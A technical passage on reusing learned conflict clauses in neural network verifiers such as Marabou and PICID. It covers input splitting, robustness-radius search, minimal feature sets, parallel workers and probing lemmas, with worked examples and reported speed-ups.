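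Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening their clauses to future work. Their pseudocode takes each conflict from the decision trail, and a clause built from the full trail can't close another branch of the same tree. It can be useful in a new query, though, because the search starts a new tree. A smaller input region may also fix some of the ReLUs in the clause without a split.

Suppose the verifier runs the example query with the threshold at 0.1 and splits on p first. It refutes both phases of h with p inactive, then runs out of time. The store now contains two clauses:

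- p is active or h is inactive
- p is active or h is active

The next query restricts t to [-1, 0]. The bounds now fix p as inactive, but they don't refute the query because the lower bound on y is still -0.3. With p inactive, the two clauses contradict each other, so CaDiCaL refutes the query without a split. If the next query instead restricts t to [0, 1], p is active and both clauses are already true, so the verifier has to split on h again.

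### Clauses from one half of the input region

Restricting t to each of these ranges is an example of input splitting, where the verifier divides the input region instead of fixing a ReLU's phase. Each half refines the original query and can inherit its clauses, but neither half refines the other because each contains inputs that the other lacks.

A clause learned in one half can therefore be false in the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the verifier splits x at 0. In the left half, x lies in [-1, 0], so h is inactive, which makes "h is inactive" a valid clause. There, y is at least 0.7, so there is no counterexample. But the right half contains the counterexample x = 1, t = -1, where h is active and y is 0.2. If the verifier copied the clause to the right half, it would exclude this counterexample. Only x = 0 would remain, where y is at least 1.2, so the verifier would wrongly return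 UNSAT.

A clause from the parent is safe in both halves. The verifier can refute "h inactive" over the whole region because y is at least 0.7 there, which gives the clause "h is active". This clause contradicts the bounds in the left half, confirming that there is no counterexample there, and agrees with the bounds in the right half.

Some clauses learned in one half are nevertheless true in the other. If the verifier splits t at 0 instead, it can learn "h is active" in the left half from the same bound of 0.7. That bound doesn't depend on the range of t, so the clause also holds in the right half. The refinement relation can't establish this, because it depends only on the queries as a whole and not on how the verifier derived each clause.

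The verifier could share clauses between the halves by adding the input range as a condition, as in "t is above 0 or h is active". It could then drop the condition whenever the refutation didn't need it, as it does with an irrelevant phase fix.

Elsaleh and colleagues pass clauses only from a region to the regions inside it. Their program tries the whole region first. If that times out, it cuts the widest input range at its midpoint and solves the left half, including any further splits, before the right half. Each half inherits the clauses of every region that contains it. The program uses none of the clauses it learned in the left half when it solves the right half.

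### Robustness radius

The evaluation compares Marabou with and without inherited clauses on three tasks. The first is to find, to within 0.001, the radius at which an MNIST classifier's answer can change. The classifier has two layers of 256 ReLUs.

The search starts with a radius known to be safe and a larger one known to have a counterexample, and it repeatedly tests a radius in between. Each query inherits clauses only from earlier queries with larger radii. For example, if the verifier finds a counterexample at radius 0.04 and then proves that 0.02 is safe, the next query, at 0.03, can use the clauses from 0.04 but not those from 0.02. The search never reuses clauses from a query it has proved safe, because every later radius is larger.

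Even so, inheritance increased the number of images for which Marabou found the radius from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. It also cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times.

### Input splitting

The second task comes closest to sharing clauses within a single search, because all the regions belong to one original query. Its queries come from a program that trains a neural network as a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The program alternates between training the certificate and verifying it, and adds any counterexamples to the training data. Marabou solved 189 of the program's 680 queries without splitting, so Elsaleh and colleagues compared the two versions only on the other 491.

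The first attempt at each query had a limit of 5 seconds, and each further split multiplied the limit by 1.5. The whole task had a limit of 1,200 seconds. Inheritance reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92, and Marabou solved all 491 queries instead of 489. Even if each of the 189 excluded easy queries had taken the full 5 seconds both with and without inheritance, the speed-up over all 680 would be about 1.88.

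The number of times that inherited clauses had an effect is surprisingly small. Elsaleh and colleagues count each subproblem that the clauses closed and each phase that they forced:

| Task | Clauses recorded | Effects of inherited clauses | Average time saved (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 107.4 | 8.2 | 82.1 |
| Input splitting | 7.9 | 1.7 | 40.2 |

If the clauses account for all the time saved, each effect saved about 10 seconds in the first task and 24 in the second. This is plausible because refuting a subproblem also took a long time, about 2.2 seconds in the first task and 5.6 in the second (the average time with inheritance divided by the number of recorded clauses). One effect would then have saved the time of four or five refutations, which can happen if it closes a subproblem near the top of the tree. In input splitting, the saving can be larger still, because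 a query that finishes just before its time limit doesn't have to be split.

Inheritance may not be the only difference between the two versions. Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so that it can keep the encoded network in memory and replace only the input and output constraints between queries. They don't say whether the baseline has this change. Encoding the network should take only a small part of a run that lasts several seconds, so this change probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Running the new version with no inherited clauses would have shown how much of the gain comes from inheritance.

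In the plots that compare individual running times, most tasks finished faster with inheritance, but some took longer.

### Minimal sufficient feature sets

The third task is to explain a classifier's answer by finding a set of pixels that guarantees it. If those pixels keep their values, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other pixels take. The set is minimal if removing any one pixel from it would break the guarantee.

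The search begins with every pixel fixed and tries to free them in groups. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the group stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample or times out, the search tries a smaller group. More pixels then stay fixed, which shrinks the input region and makes the new query a refinement of the failed one.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of German traffic signs with a convolutional network. Only 70 images produced any conflicts that a later query could inherit. On those 70, inheritance reduced the average size of the final set by about 0.5%, from 848.5 to 844.2. For roughly the first 20 seconds, the version without inheritance was sometimes slightly ahead, which they attribute to the overhead of recording conflicts. After that, inheritance tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

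The published pseudocode also repeats some queries. Suppose the program fails to free pixels 1 to 4 together, then succeeds with 1 and 2. Next it tries to free 3 and 4 while 1 and 2 remain free, which is the same query that failed earlier. Trying again with more clauses might help if the first attempt timed out, but if it found a counterexample, the answer is already known. Inherited clauses could speed up the repeated query, but skipping it would save more time. The code may differ from the pseudocode here.

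### Parallel workers

Parallel search raises the same problem as input splitting, because each worker solves a different part of one query. PICID's workers take subqueries from a queue and start a separate SAT solver for each, giving it the assumptions that define the subquery. The workers don't exchange clauses, so several may refute the same combination of phases.

Isac and colleagues leave sharing between workers to future work. They expect it to also make proofs smaller, because the workers may derive similar lemmas separately. On the ACAS Xu queries that all the compared verifiers solved, checking a proof took an average of 114 seconds for ordinary PICID and 288 seconds for the parallel version.

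A shared clause would have to include the negation of every subquery assumption used to derive it. Suppose one worker assumes that g is inactive and another assumes that g is active. The first worker refutes "h active" using g = 0, which gives y ≥ 0.2, above the threshold of 0.1. If g = 0 came from that worker's assumption about g, the clause has to be "g is active or h is inactive". If the worker derived g = 0 from h being active, the clause can be just "h is inactive".

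The longer clause is already true wherever g is active, so only the shorter one helps the second worker. A clause can therefore save another worker time only if it leaves out every assumption on which the two workers disagree.

PICID could identify these assumptions by treating the worker's assumptions as decisions, since its existing method traces a refutation back to the decisions behind it. If the subqueries divide the input region, the SAT solver would also need a new Boolean variable, such as "t is above 0", for each dividing line.

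Each variable also has to stand for the same ReLU in every worker. PICID already ensures this, because it preprocesses the network once and the workers do no further preprocessing.

Finally, PICID would have to connect each shared clause to its proof. All the workers write to one proof file, so a worker could refer to steps another has written, but those steps would have to come before any step that uses the clause. If the clause's derivation contained a hole, the proofs of every worker that used the clause would depend on that hole. DeepCDCL's search threads already exchange clauses through a common pool, but they don't produce proofs.

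### Several properties of the same region

Queries can also differ only in their forbidden outputs. Isac and colleagues divide each MNIST query into nine because PICID can't yet handle a property that joins several constraints with "or". Each new query checks whether one wrong digit can win. All nine refine the original query, but in general none refines another, so a conflict clause learned when checking for a misreading as 3 may be false when checking for a misreading as 8.

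Lemmas from probing can depend on the query, contrary to Davis and Wu's claim, because they are proved only for inputs that satisfy the whole query. The verifier therefore cannot safely share all of them among the nine queries. In the example network, probing h with the threshold at 0.1 gives the unit lemma "h is inactive". If the threshold were 0.3, this lemma would exclude every counterexample.

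Other lemmas from the same probes do hold for every property. For example, "If h is active, then g is inactive" follows from the pre-activations x and -x alone, apart from the tie at x = 0. The verifier could collect only lemmas of this kind by leaving out the property while probing. It would find fewer lemmas, but it could use them for all nine queries after a single round of probing. On MNIST, where Davis and Wu report a median of 38 seconds of probing per query, this could save several minutes per image.

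Davis and Wu also suggest carrying the implication graph from one query to the next, citing the result on refinement. Reusing the graph this way is sound whenever the new query refines the old one, even for lemmas that depend on the property. They haven't tested whether it saves time.
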